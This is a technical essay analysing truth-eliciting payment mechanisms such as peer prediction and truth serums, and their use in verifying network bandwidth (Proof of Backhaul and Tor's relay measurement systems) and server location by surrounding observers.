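The remaining case is an observer who forecasts honestly but reports the wrong signal. She avoids the mismatch penalty only if the false signal would have led her to the same forecast as the true one, which stochastic relevance rules out. If she reports the true signal but declares the wrong π, she also incurs this penalty.

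Milionis and colleagues leave this part of the proof to a 2021 working paper by Prelec on a "bilateral" truth serum. Prelec's original version compares each respondent with a crowd and pays the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) gives an example in which 33% of respondents correctly answered "no" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while the group had predicted 23%. "No" therefore earns log(0.33/0.23) = 0.36 and "yes" earns −0.14.

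Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium when the sample is infinitely large. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to language models, notes that large finite groups also suffice, but the required size depends on people's prior beliefs, which the mechanism doesn't have access to. Witkowski and Parkes, in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, reduced the required size to three for yes-or-no signals.

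The bilateral version needs only two people. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) describes it as using pairs of forecasts, such as those a person makes before and after receiving her signal. Collecting the first of these forecasts requires reaching her before she has seen anything. The cross-checking mechanism avoids this requirement because an observer can read the earlier probability off the distribution the source announces.

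Schoenebeck and Yu avoid the timing problem by adding a third person. In one of their two mechanisms, Alice forecasts Bob's report, sees Chloe's report, and then forecasts Bob's again. Bob earns the improvement in Alice's logarithmic score. This gives him a reason to be honest because, on average, Chloe's signal improves a forecast of Bob's as much as Bob's improves a forecast of Chloe's.

With the quadratic rule, the two amounts can differ and the mechanism can fail. In Schoenebeck and Yu's counterexample, which has three possible signals, Bob earns 0.0878 on average by reporting honestly and 0.0990 by reporting the second signal whenever he sees the first. The mechanism also needs a stronger form of stochastic relevance, in which Bob's signal must sometimes affect what Alice expects of Chloe even after Alice has accounted for her own signal. Milionis and colleagues say they could have built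 similar theorems on these mechanisms.

### When the announcement leaves nothing to predict

In the peer-prediction example at the start, the two tests erred independently. The readings were correlated only because nobody knew whether the connection was good. The cross-checking mechanism removes that uncertainty before the observers make their forecasts.

Suppose the source truthfully announces that the connection is good and that each test reads "high" with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Whatever an observer reads, she now gives her partner an 80% chance of reading "high". She would have made the same forecast before seeing her own reading, so the log ratio is zero. If she reports the opposite of her reading and declares the matching π, the log ratio and the mismatch term are still zero. Honesty therefore pays her no more than this misreport, as would be the case under a flat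 fee.

Milionis and colleagues do not mention this consequence, though it follows directly from their formula. Their theorem formally excludes the case by assuming stochastic relevance for every distribution in a feasible set. But they also suggest that this assumption would hold in their model of bandwidth networks, because each observer gets an independent estimate centred on the source's quality. Every feasible set in that model consists of distributions with independent signals, so one observer's estimate is informative about another's only to someone who doesn't yet know the distribution D.

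When several signals lead to the same beliefs, the paper lets observers report any one of them. If signals are independent, all possible signals lead to the same beliefs. Observers then lose nothing by making up their reports, and the scoring rule may be testing the source against invented numbers.

Prelec's original serum has a related weakness. As *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* notes, Prelec recognised that the gain from honesty shrinks towards zero when the share of respondents giving each answer is public knowledge.

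Collecting the forecasts before the source makes its announcement would restore the incentive in the example. The observers would still be unsure about the connection, their readings would be correlated, and honesty would again earn 0.066. However, they would need shared beliefs about how common good connections are and how sources behave, which they didn't need when the announcement came first. Testing at the same moment can also help if the same unpredictable disturbance affects both tests.

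Independence does no harm when signals contain no noise. If the announced distribution allows each observer only one possible reading, the log ratio is again zero, but an observer's false report incurs an infinite mismatch penalty because her partner considered it impossible.

The assumption is also slightly too weak for this payment rule. It concerns what an observer's signal reveals about all the others' signals taken together, but the mechanism pays her for forecasting one partner's signal. Suppose two observers' readings are independent coin flips and a third reads "high" exactly when the first two differ. Any two readings together determine the third, so the assumption holds. But every pair is independent, so all the log ratios are zero and honesty only ties with misreporting. Prelec's result, on which the proof relies, assumes relevance within pairs. The designer could make the same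 assumption, or ask each observer for a joint forecast of everyone else's signals.

### A payout without a ceiling

The theorem allows all observers to multiply the probability that the source announced by the same factor c, where 0 < c ≤ 1, and declare the result. The factor cancels out of the mismatch term, but it makes every π_j smaller and so raises every observer's reward by log(1/c). At c = 0.001, each observer receives an extra 6.9, about a hundred times the reward for honesty in the example. At one in a trillion the extra is 27.6, and it grows without limit as c approaches 0.

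An observer who lowers her π alone only incurs a mismatch penalty. But the group gains by agreeing on a tiny c. Every c gives a strict equilibrium, so no observer then has a reason to leave the agreement.

This affects the second half of the theorem, which concerns less informative equilibria, where the reports lose some of the information in the signals. Milionis and colleagues prove that for any such equilibrium, there is a truthful one with a strictly higher total payoff. Part of the argument comes from information theory. If c is 1, an honest observer's average log ratio is the *mutual information* between her signal and her partner's, which measures how much each reveals about the other. Processing a signal can never increase this quantity. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) builds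 a general method on this fact and uses it to simplify the analysis of Prelec's serum.

The source's score, however, can rise when the observers stop reporting honestly, because predictable reports are easier to forecast. Take the two observers from the example, with the quadratic rule for the source and c = 1. If everyone is honest, the source earns 1.28 on average and each observer earns 1.07, for a total of 3.41. Suppose instead that the observers always say "high" and always name the same fixed value, while the source names that value and announces that both reports will be "high". Nobody gains by deviating alone. The source earns 2 and each observer earns 1, for a total of 4.

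The proof makes up such differences by choosing a smaller c for the truthful equilibrium. Here, anything below about 0.75 is enough. But the observers who always say "high" can also choose a smaller c. For every uninformative equilibrium there is a truthful one that pays more, and in this example, for every truthful equilibrium there is an uninformative one that pays more. The theorem is correct as stated, but it gives no reason to expect participants to settle on the truth because it pays better. (Milionis and colleagues have a separate argument against uninformative equilibria, based on the chance that one observer is always honest, which a later section examines.)

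The designer can easily remove the free factor by having the mechanism calculate each π from the announced distribution, which it already has. For honesty to pay the most in total in the example, she would also have to shrink the source's score to less than about 18% of its size while leaving the bonus unchanged. If she cares only about strictness, she could replace the log ratio at the front of the observer's reward with a quadratic score for the forecast. That caps an observer's pay at 2, but always saying "high" would then earn 2, while honesty would earn only 1.56.

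Even with c fixed, if everyone swaps the words "high" and "low", they all earn as much as they would by being honest, as in the earlier peer-prediction example. The theorem does not cover such relabelling. Schoenebeck and Yu also set it aside, remarking that it takes as much effort as telling the truth.

### Signals that fit no value

The proof that the source is honest starts from a distribution in L_x, but the model also lets the source choose a distribution that fits no value. Under some scoring rules, the source would prefer such a distribution.

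Suppose there are three observers with two possible readings each, and that all eight combinations are equally likely under every distribution in L_x. With the logarithmic rule, an honest source earns log(1/8) + 1 = −1.08. Now suppose the source can force one particular combination every time, although no value of x allows this. If it forecasts exactly that combination, it loses the bonus of 1, but its forecast is perfect, so it earns log 1 = 0. This is 1.08 more than an honest source earns, and the designer learns nothing about x.

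The quadratic rule prevents this. The honest source earns 1/8 + 1 = 1.125, while the one that forces a combination earns 1. An accurate forecast scores more than 0 and at most 1 under this rule, so a bonus of 1 is always enough. But the designer has to scale the bonus with the score. If she doubles the score to raise the stakes but leaves the bonus at 1, the honest source earns 1.25 and the one that forces a combination earns 2. Milionis and colleagues allow any strictly proper rule and do not discuss the size of the bonus.

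A source can also lie about the distribution, and then rescaling doesn't help. Take two observers and a server that passes each test independently, with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor. The honest owner of a poor server earns 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 under the quadratic rule. Suppose she can make it pass every test, which no server is supposed to do. She says "good" and announces the good server's distribution. The observers recognize that distribution as a good server's and say "good" too, so she gets the bonus. Her score is 2 × 0.81 − 0.67 = 0.95, for a total of 1.95, which is more than the 1.67 an honest owner of a good server earns.

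The published proof doesn't cover this plan. It relies on the claim that a strictly proper rule always leads the source to announce the distribution it chose. That claim holds when the distribution belongs to L_x, but when the distribution fits no value, a false announcement can win the bonus, which can be worth more than the loss of accuracy.

The designer can close the gap by including in each source's feasible set every distribution the source can produce. A truthful report then always earns both the best available score and the bonus. For example, if a poor server can pass every test, then passing every test belongs in L_poor. The owner of a poor server that passes every test now earns 2 by admitting that it is poor and 1.95 by calling it good. But this approach conflicts with the advice to draw the sets narrowly, and the margin may be thin, as in this example, where it is 0.05.

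### What the participants have to know and want

The participants need to know much more than the mechanism's operator. The observers must know the feasible sets to look up the announced distribution, and be able to work out what their own signal implies about their partner's. The model assumes that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

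Baillon and Xu (2021) note in *Simple bets to elicit private signals* that earlier truth serums also relied on shared prior beliefs. The cross-checking mechanism makes agreement easier by giving all observers the same announced distribution. But an observer who suspects the announcement is false will make different forecasts from one who trusts it, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Survey researchers have sometimes dealt with the difficulty by not explaining the formula. Prelec describes a 2012 survey that told respondents the formula rewarded truthful answers and that they didn't need to understand it. Prelec's slides call this the "intimidation" method. It is unlikely to work on the operators of a computer network, who can program their machines to look for whatever earns the most, including a very small c.

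Like standard peer prediction, the theorem also assumes that people care only about their average reward (risk neutrality). In the example with the shared disturbance, an honest observer receives 1.307 with probability 0.68 and 0.554 with probability 0.32, including the bonus. If she skipped the test, reported "high", declared a π of 0.393 and forecast "high" with probability 0.593, she would receive 0.79 whatever her partner reported. That is less than the 1.07 she would average by being honest, but a very cautious person might prefer the certainty. Anyone paid a fixed sum for scoring above 0.7 would also prefer to skip the test, because doing so always earns the payment, while honesty earns it only 68% of the time.

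The lottery payments of Zhang and colleagues are a partial answer, but they work only for scores with a known minimum and maximum. The cross-checking mechanism's scores have no maximum if c is unrestricted, and no minimum if observers can give a probability close to zero to something that then happens. To use lotteries, the designer would first have to calculate π herself and set a lowest permitted forecast, such as 1%. Zhang and colleagues think that, without lotteries, payments based on estimates of mutual information are unlikely to satisfy people with every attitude to risk.

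*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for rankings, which pays each person by the number of pairs of items she orders the same way as one randomly chosen peer. If everyone else is honest, she is at least as likely to reach any given payment by ranking honestly as by lying, so even a cautious person has no reason to lie. This could suit a customer who needs to know only which of several servers is fastest. However, the model treats the items alike before anyone evaluates them and assumes that errors don't favour particular items, an assumption that fails if an owner speeds up the tests of one server.

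### Doing without forecasts

The cross-checking mechanism can work with a single round of signals because observers also report forecasts. Many designers would rather ask only for signals and infer the relationship between observers from their reports on many similar tasks. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) works out how many tasks two people must share for this to be possible.

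The goal is a payment whose average equals some measure of the information shared by the two sets of reports. The measure must be zero when the reports are unrelated, and it must never rise when someone distorts her reports. With three or fewer shared tasks, the only such measure is always zero, so it rewards nobody. With four or five tasks and yes-or-no signals, the only useful measure, up to scale, is determinant mutual information. With six or more tasks, there are others. If the number of tasks can vary at random, an average of fewer than three can be enough.

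For any fixed number of tasks, no payment formula based only on signal reports has an average exactly equal to ordinary mutual information (0.066 in the example) in every case. Observers can earn that average in one round if they also forecast their partners' signals, but this requires the designer to ask more complicated questions.

Aznag and colleagues also assume that every task's pair of signals comes from the same distribution and that each person uses the same strategy throughout. A source that can choose a new D for each test may break the first assumption. For example, it could make both tests pass in some rounds and both fail in others, so that the reports look informative about the server when they only reflect the source's schedule.

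## When the source can distort in only one direction: the case of bandwidth

The owner of an internet line can slow it down but can't make it carry more than its capacity. Source identifiability fails here, but a designer can often still make lying a bad strategy.

In the bandwidth model of Milionis and colleagues, x is the maximum speed of the source's line. Each observer independently draws an estimate of x that cannot exceed x. Independence suits observers who test one after another. If they tested at the same time, they would share the line, and the model would need a limit on the sum of their readings.

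The model also assumes that at least one observer has some chance of seeing the full speed when the source allows it. An observer whose own connection is limited to 50 Mbit/s (megabits per second) can't tell a 100 Mbit/s line from a 1,000 Mbit/s one, and if no observer can measure the full speed, no payment rule can verify it.

Even with well-connected observers, the owner of a 1,000 Mbit/s line can throttle it to 100 Mbit/s, and every reading will then look like that of a 100 Mbit/s line. The feasible sets of the two lines therefore overlap, so the impossibility theorem applies.

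### What the weaker guarantee covers

Milionis and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker property. They call honest reporting *quasi-strict* for the source if, when the observers are honest, the source earns strictly less by claiming any speed above its true speed than by reporting honestly. The definition places no condition on claims below the true speed.

The cross-checking mechanism stays the same except for one instruction. An announced distribution can now fit more than one speed, so the observers name the highest speed that has a nonzero probability under it. If the source announces the true distribution, no observer names a speed above x, and a source that claims a speed above x loses the bonus for agreement.

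This argument assumes that the source announces the distribution it chose, and it fails if the source lies even slightly. Suppose a line runs at a steady 100 Mbit/s, so that two observers both read 100. Under the quadratic rule, an honest owner earns a perfect score of 1 and the bonus of 1. If she instead announces that the second observer has a 1% chance of reading 1,000, both observers name 1,000, as instructed. She can then claim 1,000 too, ten times the true speed, and keep the bonus, while her score drops by only 0.0002, to 0.9998. Larger payments don't solve the problem, because she can make the invented probability smaller.

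The designer could tell observers to ignore any speed that has a probability below 10%. The same lie would then cost at least 0.02, and larger payments can make that loss big enough to deter it. But an honest line would have to show its full speed to some observer at least 10% of the time.

Underclaiming is a bigger problem than the term "quasi-strict" suggests, because it can earn the owner more than telling the truth. The scoring rule gives more for predictable readings. If a 500 Mbit/s line fluctuates, so that each observer independently reads 500 or 250 with equal probability, its honest owner earns 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. She earns 2 if she throttles the line to a steady 100 and reports 100. She could also throttle it to 100 and then use the invented 1% chance to claim 1,000, which earns 1.9998, so in this example the original rule doesn't deter overclaiming either.

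A larger bonus for faster lines would discourage throttling, but it would also increase the reward for falsely claiming a small chance of high speed. The bonus therefore has to depend on the speeds that observers report seeing.

### Paying for demonstrated speed

Assume for now that the tests are exact, the observers are honest and a line is either fast or slow. The designer pays a source 2 if it claims to be fast and tests as fast, 1 if it claims to be slow and tests as slow, and nothing if the claim and the readings disagree.

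The owner of a fast line earns 2 by running it at full speed and saying so, but only 1 by throttling it and calling it slow. The owner of a slow line earns 1 by being honest and 0 by claiming to be fast. The honest plan is therefore the only best plan for each owner.

As in the earlier comparison of whole plans, this is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because an owner would gain from lying only after throttling a fast line, which she has no reason to do. Honesty is strictly best on the path of play, meaning in the situations that arise when everyone follows their best plan.

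The same reasoning gives a test for any finite number of possible values. For each value, the designer chooses one distribution of signals that an honest source should produce. She then draws an arrow from value a to value b if a source with value a could also produce the distribution she chose for b. Payments can make every honest plan strictly best if and only if the arrows form no cycle.

A cycle rules out truthful elicitation. A successful imitator receives, on average, exactly what an honest source with the imitated value would receive. So if a can imitate b, an honest a must earn more than an honest b. In a cycle, each value would have to earn more than the next, so the first would have to earn more than itself.

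If there is no cycle, the designer can rank the values so that every arrow points downwards. She pays 1 to an honest source with the lowest value, 2 to the next, and so on, and nothing to a source whose signals don't fit its claim. A source that imitates another value therefore earns less than it would by being honest, and any other lie earns nothing. This half of the argument requires enough tests to recognise the chosen distributions reliably, and the arrows must include any imitation a source could achieve by switching between distributions from one test to the next.

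The designer's choice of distributions can determine whether fast and slow lines can imitate each other. If the designer lets a fast line qualify with a test throttled to 100 Mbit/s, a slow line can imitate it. The fast line can also imitate the slow one, so there is a cycle. Requiring a test at full speed breaks the cycle because the slow line can no longer imitate the fast one.

The ranking depends on which sources can imitate which others, and it may not match what the customer values. With bandwidth it happens to match, because faster lines are both harder to imitate and more useful. The two conflict when poor sources can pass for good ones, as in the earlier case of a company that gives test traffic priority. Milionis and colleagues liken their bandwidth problem to judging a job candidate from references. The two problems have the same structure if the candidate can only hide her ability,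 but many candidates are more interested in exaggerating it.

### What identifiability would add

Under the no-cycle rule, the owner of a fast line can still pass it off as a slow one, but the designer sets payments that make this unprofitable. The difference in payment must therefore exceed anything the owner could gain elsewhere by understating her speed. If she could secretly sell her spare capacity for $5, a fast line would have to earn over $5 more than a slow one. With ten speed grades and the same $5 gain from any understatement, each grade must earn over $5 more than the one below it, so the fastest line must earn over $45 more than the slowest.

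If the source were identifiable, a false claim could never come with the signals of an honest one, so the designer could heavily penalize any mismatch. With exact tests, honest sources would never pay the penalty, and she could raise it above the outside gain without raising anyone's normal pay. With noisy tests, she could use a bet that costs honest sources nothing on average.

Economists have studied one-sided lying for decades under the name of partially verifiable information. In Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), the claims a person can make depend on their true type. Under the paper's nested range condition, a designer loses nothing by considering only honest schemes. The condition is that if a can pass for b, and b can pass for c, then a can also pass for c.

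The condition holds for bandwidth, since a line that can be throttled from 1,000 to 500 and from 500 to 100 can also be throttled directly from 1,000 to 100. When the condition fails, a designer may do better by letting some people lie. For example, she may want to reward b and c but not a, when a can pass for b but not for c, and b can pass for c. If she rewards people for claiming to be b, a will claim it too. If she rewards only the claim to be c, b can make that claim falsely but a can't, so only b and c get the reward.

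Later work looks at evidence, such as documents, that people can withhold but not forge. Jesse Bull and Joel Watson, in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (2007), define a condition called evidentiary normality, under which each person has one bundle of evidence that proves everything she could prove with any other. A full-speed test fits this condition well, because showing that a line can carry 1,000 Mbit/s also shows that it can carry 500. The applied researcher in the earlier hiring example had no such bundle, because she needed different venues against different rivals.

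This literature assumes that the designer can see the evidence. In a bandwidth network, she has only observers' reports of it, and the cross-checking mechanism gives observers no strict incentive to be honest when their readings are independent. Engineers who measure bandwidth have mostly relied on assumptions about how many measurers are honest.

### Proof of Backhaul

Some decentralized wireless networks pay people to host access points. An access point's usefulness is limited by the broadband line behind it, known as the backhaul. In *Proof of Backhaul*, Sheng, Yadav and colleagues (2024) describe a way to measure the bandwidth of that line without trusting its owner or any single tester. Some of the researchers worked at the company Witness Chain.

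An ordinary speed test needs a server with a faster connection than the line it is testing. Proof of Backhaul instead combines many slower senders, called challengers. In one test, ten challengers with 25 Mbit/s each measured a 250 Mbit/s line. The challengers time their packets to reach the line together, so that the line becomes the bottleneck, and sign each packet so that nobody else can forge it. Once the line owner's machine has received enough packets, it returns a short cryptographic receipt. Each challenger checks that the receipt covers the packets she sent and reports how long the exchange took. A trusted verifier, which could be a blockchain program, takes the median of the reported times.

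Corrupt challengers can interfere in two main ways. One is to withhold their packets, which makes the line look slower. To keep the test from stalling, the owner's machine sends its receipt once it has as many packets as the honest challengers alone would supply. With ten challengers, of whom up to two may be corrupt, it sends the receipt after receiving eight challengers' worth of packets.

The other attack, called rushing, makes the line look faster. The two corrupt challengers send their packets to the owner over a separate fast connection, or give her their signing keys so she can produce the packets herself. Only six challengers' worth of data then has to travel over the line, but the owner gets credit for eight. This inflates the measured speed by a factor of 8/6, or 1.33, so the protocol multiplies every result by 6/8.

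| Line speed (Mbit/s) | What two of the ten challengers do | Measured speed | Certified speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | follow the protocol | 246 | 184 |
| 1,000 | follow the protocol | 921 | 691 |
| 250 | rush their packets | 331 | 249 |
| 250 | withhold their packets | 241 | 181 |

The correction is (1 − 2β)/(1 − β), where β is the largest share of corrupt challengers the protocol allows for. Sheng and colleagues prove that no owner can inflate the certified speed as long as β is below one third, or below one half if the verifier has a sufficiently accurate timer. The proof assumes that the other challengers follow the protocol, whether or not doing so is in their interest.

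This protection also reduces the credit that honest owners receive, because the correction applies even when nobody cheats. At β = 0.2 they receive credit for three quarters of the measured speed, and this share falls to half as β approaches one third. The loss would be larger without signatures, because a challenger could then deny having sent a packet, and the guaranteed accuracy at β = 0.2 would be 50% instead of 75%.

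The limit also applies to the challengers chosen for a particular test, so a mostly honest pool may not be enough. If a fifth of a large pool is corrupt, a random group of ten will contain three or more corrupt challengers about 32% of the time. Three rushing challengers can get a line certified at 1.2 times its true speed when the correction allows for only two. About 12% of groups will contain four or more corrupt challengers, which is more than the basic protocol can handle at any setting. With 100 challengers and a correction that allows for 33 corrupt ones, the chance of exceeding the limit is below one in 1,000, but honest lines get credit for only about half their speed.

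Proof of Backhaul includes no measure to stop an owner from throttling her own line. If the network pays more for a higher certified speed, she has no reason to throttle it unless she can earn more from the capacity elsewhere. The protocol also has little defence against outsiders who flood the line with junk traffic during a test, a problem Sheng and colleagues leave to future work.

### Tor's relays

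Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, has dealt with the same problem for longer. It passes encrypted traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays, normally three. To spread the load, users' software picks faster relays more often. An attacker therefore has a reason to exaggerate her relays' speed even though nobody pays her for bandwidth. Doing so attracts more traffic, which makes it easier to identify users by matching what enters the network with what leaves it.

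For years, Tor used a system called TorFlow, which set each relay's weight by multiplying the relay's self-reported speed by the ratio of its speed in a test download to the average. A relay could lie about its speed. It could also recognise the test and hold back other traffic during it. *FlashFlow* (Traudt, Jansen and Johnson, 2020) cites demonstrated attacks that multiplied a relay's weight, and so its share of the traffic, by 89 to 177.

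TorFlow was also inaccurate when nobody was cheating. A relay's report was based on the highest traffic rate it had sustained for ten seconds in the past five days, so a fast relay with few users looked slow. Traudt and colleagues flooded the relays with traffic for 20 seconds each and measured 4,867 of them. The estimated capacity of the whole network rose by about 200 Gbit/s, or roughly 50%. A fast line can thus look slow by accident, and someone has to load it fully to measure its capacity.

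Two proposals had relays measure one another. In one, Snader and Borisov's *EigenSpeed*, each relay records the average speed of its connections with every other relay. Tor's authorities then weight each relay's observations by that relay's own standing, starting from a set of trusted relays, and repeat the calculation until the weights settle.

The relays' physical limits don't restrict what they report about each other. According to Traudt and colleagues, a group of lying relays could inflate its total weight by a factor of 7.4 to 28.1, depending on how many relays were trusted. Attackers who controlled 2% of the network could also make up to 20% of the honest relays look malicious and get them removed. A more basic objection, raised in a 2012 comment on the Tor Project's bug tracker entry *Evaluate Active EigenSpeed/Hybrid Eigenspeed*, is that the method couldn't measure fast relays, so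 Tor had never used it.

*PeerFlow* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) proposed counting the bytes that relays exchange in ordinary use. If trusted relays hold a share τ of the total weight, an attacker can inflate her weight by a factor of at most 2/τ, which is 10 when τ is 20%. If no relay is trusted, an attacker who starts with more than 4% of the weight can eventually gain an arbitrarily large share.

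FlashFlow went back to dedicated measurers. A team sends a relay as much traffic as it can handle for 30 seconds, and the relay must decrypt the data and send it back. The team checks about one packet in 100,000. A test of a 250 Mbit/s relay involves about 1.8 million packets, so a relay that faked a quarter of them would escape detection only about 1% of the time.

The relay can keep serving users during the test, as long as their traffic is at most a quarter of the total. The team can't see this traffic and has to accept the relay's figure up to that limit. A dishonest relay can drop its users, devote its whole line to the test and still report the maximum user traffic, which inflates its result by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33. Proof of Backhaul's remedy, a uniform discount, wouldn't help because Tor sends traffic to relays according to their relative speeds, which a uniform discount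 doesn't change.

In FlashFlow, several teams measure each relay at random times, and Tor's directory authorities, which publish the list of relays, take the median result. In the simplest arrangement, a majority of the teams must be honest. In tests on the internet, FlashFlow's estimates were within 11% of the true capacity 95% of the time. Simulations suggest that one team with three 1 Gbit/s machines could measure the whole network in about five hours.

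| System | Who measures | Who must be honest | Largest inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorFlow | Tor's authorities, using the relay's own report | the relay itself | 177 times |
| EigenSpeed | other relays | trusted relays, here 20% | 21.5 times |
| PeerFlow | other relays | trusted relays, here 20% of weight | 10 times |
| FlashFlow | dedicated teams | a majority of teams | 1.33 times |
| Proof of Backhaul | randomly chosen challengers | more than two thirds of those chosen | none |

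The figures for TorFlow and EigenSpeed come from particular attacks, so other attacks might do better. The last three figures are calculated limits. Two of FlashFlow's three designers also worked on PeerFlow, and they made the comparison of the Tor systems.

### Borrowed capacity

A slow line can look fast by borrowing capacity from another line that nobody is testing at the time, and all these limits depend on the assumption that it can't. In *MirageFlow*, Sendner, Stang and colleagues (2024) put several relays on one server and gave the server's full resources to whichever relay was being tested. In a private test network, this multiplied the measured bandwidth by nearly the number of relays. They calculate that ten servers, each with 109 relays and 100 megabytes per second of bandwidth, could gain control of half of Tor's traffic.

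By then, Tor had replaced TorFlow with a newer scanner called sbws. Sendner and colleagues found that relays could still easily recognise its tests, because test traffic passed through two relays instead of the usual three. Adding a third relay wouldn't be enough to hide the test traffic, because their classifier, trained on three-relay circuits, could recognise it from five packets with over 99% accuracy.

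They argue that FlashFlow would also be vulnerable, since it tells a relay when a test begins. In 2020, Traudt and colleagues had acknowledged the problem of shared machines and the possibility that a relay could pass FlashFlow's tests while carrying almost no real traffic. Throttling is one-sided only with respect to what a line can carry, which is what FlashFlow measures. A relay that reserves its capacity for tests can look much faster than it is for its users.

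Both groups suggest testing suspect relays at the same time. Two relays that share a line can each show the line's full speed when tested separately, but their combined speed can't exceed it when they are tested together. The model of Milionis and colleagues leaves out the same kind of limit on the sum of readings, though there it would apply to several observers rather than several sources. Tor has about 7,000 relays, or about 24.5 million pairs. Testing one pair at a time for 30 seconds each would take 23 years, so in practice someone first has to work out which relays are likely to belong together.

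## Proving a location: why observers must surround the source

A server can look farther away than it is but not nearer, just as a network connection can look slower than it is but not faster. If observers surround the server, it can't fake a different location, because it would have to look nearer to some of them.

### Turning delay into distance

*Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems* (Roeschlin, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of internet traffic at roughly two thirds the speed of light, or about 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 10 ms therefore means the server is at most about 1,000 km away. It may be much closer, because cables take detours, routers queue messages, and the server can delay its reply.

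An ordinary ping (a standard test message) gives weaker evidence. Roeschlin and colleagues point out that nothing in a ping ties the reply to the request, so a server can send its reply early and look closer than it is. The observer can prevent this by putting a fresh random number in each message and requiring a reply that depends on that number. The server can then lengthen the round trip but can't shorten it.

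Milionis and colleagues model an ideal version of this, in which the observers' locations are known and their readings are exact. A source can add a different delay for each observer, so it can give each one any distance at least as long as the true one. The feasible set L_x contains the lists of distances that a source at x can produce this way and that exactly fit some possible location.

### Inside and outside the hull

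The *convex hull* of a group of observers is the smallest region with no dents or holes that contains them all. On a flat map, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the observers' positions, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

Milionis and colleagues prove that a source is identifiable if all its possible locations lie in the hull. If the possible locations include any area outside the hull, however small, the source is not identifiable. (Isolated points can be an exception. If a source has only two possible locations, outside the hull on opposite sides, each is nearer to some observer, so it can't pass for the other.)

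Suppose three observers stand at (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6) on a map where one unit is 100 km. The table shows their distances from four places, the first two inside the hull and the last two outside it.

| Observer | From (1,1) | From (2,2) | From (−1,−1) | From (−2,−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (6,0) | 5.10 | 4.47 | 7.07 | 8.25 |
| (0,6) | 5.10 | 4.47 | 7.07 | 8.25 |

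A source at (1,1) that claims to be at (2,2) can easily appear 141 km farther from the first observer. But it would also have to appear 63 km closer to each of the other two, at 447 km instead of 510 km, which it can't do.

A source at (−1,−1) that claims to be at (−2,−2) only has to appear farther from each observer. If it waits an extra 1.4 ms before answering the first observer and 1.2 ms before answering the others, all three readings fit the false claim. It couldn't pretend to be nearer than it is, so a designer could still deter the lie by paying more for nearer claims, as with bandwidth.

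The proof for locations inside the hull takes only a few lines. Let x be the true location and x′ the claimed one. Since x′ is in the hull, it equals Σ λᵢpᵢ, where the pᵢ are the observers' positions and the λᵢ are weights that add up to 1. For any point z,

Σ λᵢ|pᵢ − z|² = Σ λᵢ|pᵢ − x′|² + |z − x′|²

This follows from writing pᵢ − z as (pᵢ − x′) + (x′ − z) and expanding the square. The cross terms add up to zero because x′ is the weighted average of the pᵢ.

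Now let z be the true location x. The average squared distance from the observers to x exceeds the average to x′ by |x − x′|². At least one observer with a positive weight must therefore be nearer to the claimed location than to the true one, and the source would have to shorten that observer's reading. In the example, the weights for (2,2) are one third each. The average squared distance is 16 from (2,2) and 18 from (1,1), and the difference of 2 is the squared distance between the two points.

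This argument requires only the claimed location to be in the hull, so even a server on another continent can't fake a location inside it. But a source inside the hull can sometimes fake a location outside it. A source at (1,1) can pass for one at (−1,−1), because none of the three distances has to shrink. Full identifiability therefore requires every possible location to be inside the hull. A customer who only wants to know whether a server is in Frankfurt just needs observers around Frankfurt.

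The same proof works on a globe if distances are measured along the surface and x′ is the surface point directly above the weighted average. In principle, four evenly spaced observers could surround every place on Earth.

When readings are exact, a source earns less under the cross-checking mechanism if it announces a false location. A source at (1,1) that announces the distances for (2,2) can still get the bonus of 1, but its score under the quadratic rule is −1, so it earns 0 in total, while an honest source earns 2. Observers who make up distances risk the infinite penalty mentioned earlier.

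### How much error can hide a lie

Real readings contain errors, and claims near the edge of the hull are the most vulnerable to them. Suppose a source at (3,1) claims to be at (3,0), halfway between two observers. The claimed location is 100 km from the true one, but the source has to shorten only two distances, from 3.16 to 3.00. A timing error of 0.16 ms would be enough to hide the lie. If the source were only 50 km from (3,0), an error of 0.04 ms would be enough.

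Lies in the middle of the hull are harder to hide. The source at (1,1) that claimed to be at (2,2), 141 km away, needed to shorten two distances by 63 km. For small lies in the middle, the necessary shortening is proportional to the distance between the true and claimed locations, while at the edge it can be proportional to the square of that distance. Observers should therefore be well beyond the places they want to check.

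### Trusted verifiers in radio networks

The geometry is about twenty years older than the paper by Milionis and colleagues. Srdjan Čapkun and Jean-Pierre Hubaux described verifiable multilateration in papers on wireless positioning in 2005 and 2006. Radio stations at known positions each put an upper limit on a device's distance by timing its answers to random challenges. An authority then calculates the position that best fits these limits. It accepts that position if it lies inside a triangle of stations and agrees with the limits to within the expected error. Čapkun and Hubaux showed that a device can't fake a position inside the triangle, whether the device itself is inside or outside.

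Milionis and colleagues don't cite this work. They extend the geometry to any number of observers and dimensions, and they prove that a source is not identifiable if its possible locations include an area outside the hull. Čapkun and Hubaux trusted the stations to report their measurements. The main addition by Milionis and colleagues is to assume that observers will lie if it pays, and to design payments to prevent this.

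### Locating servers on the internet

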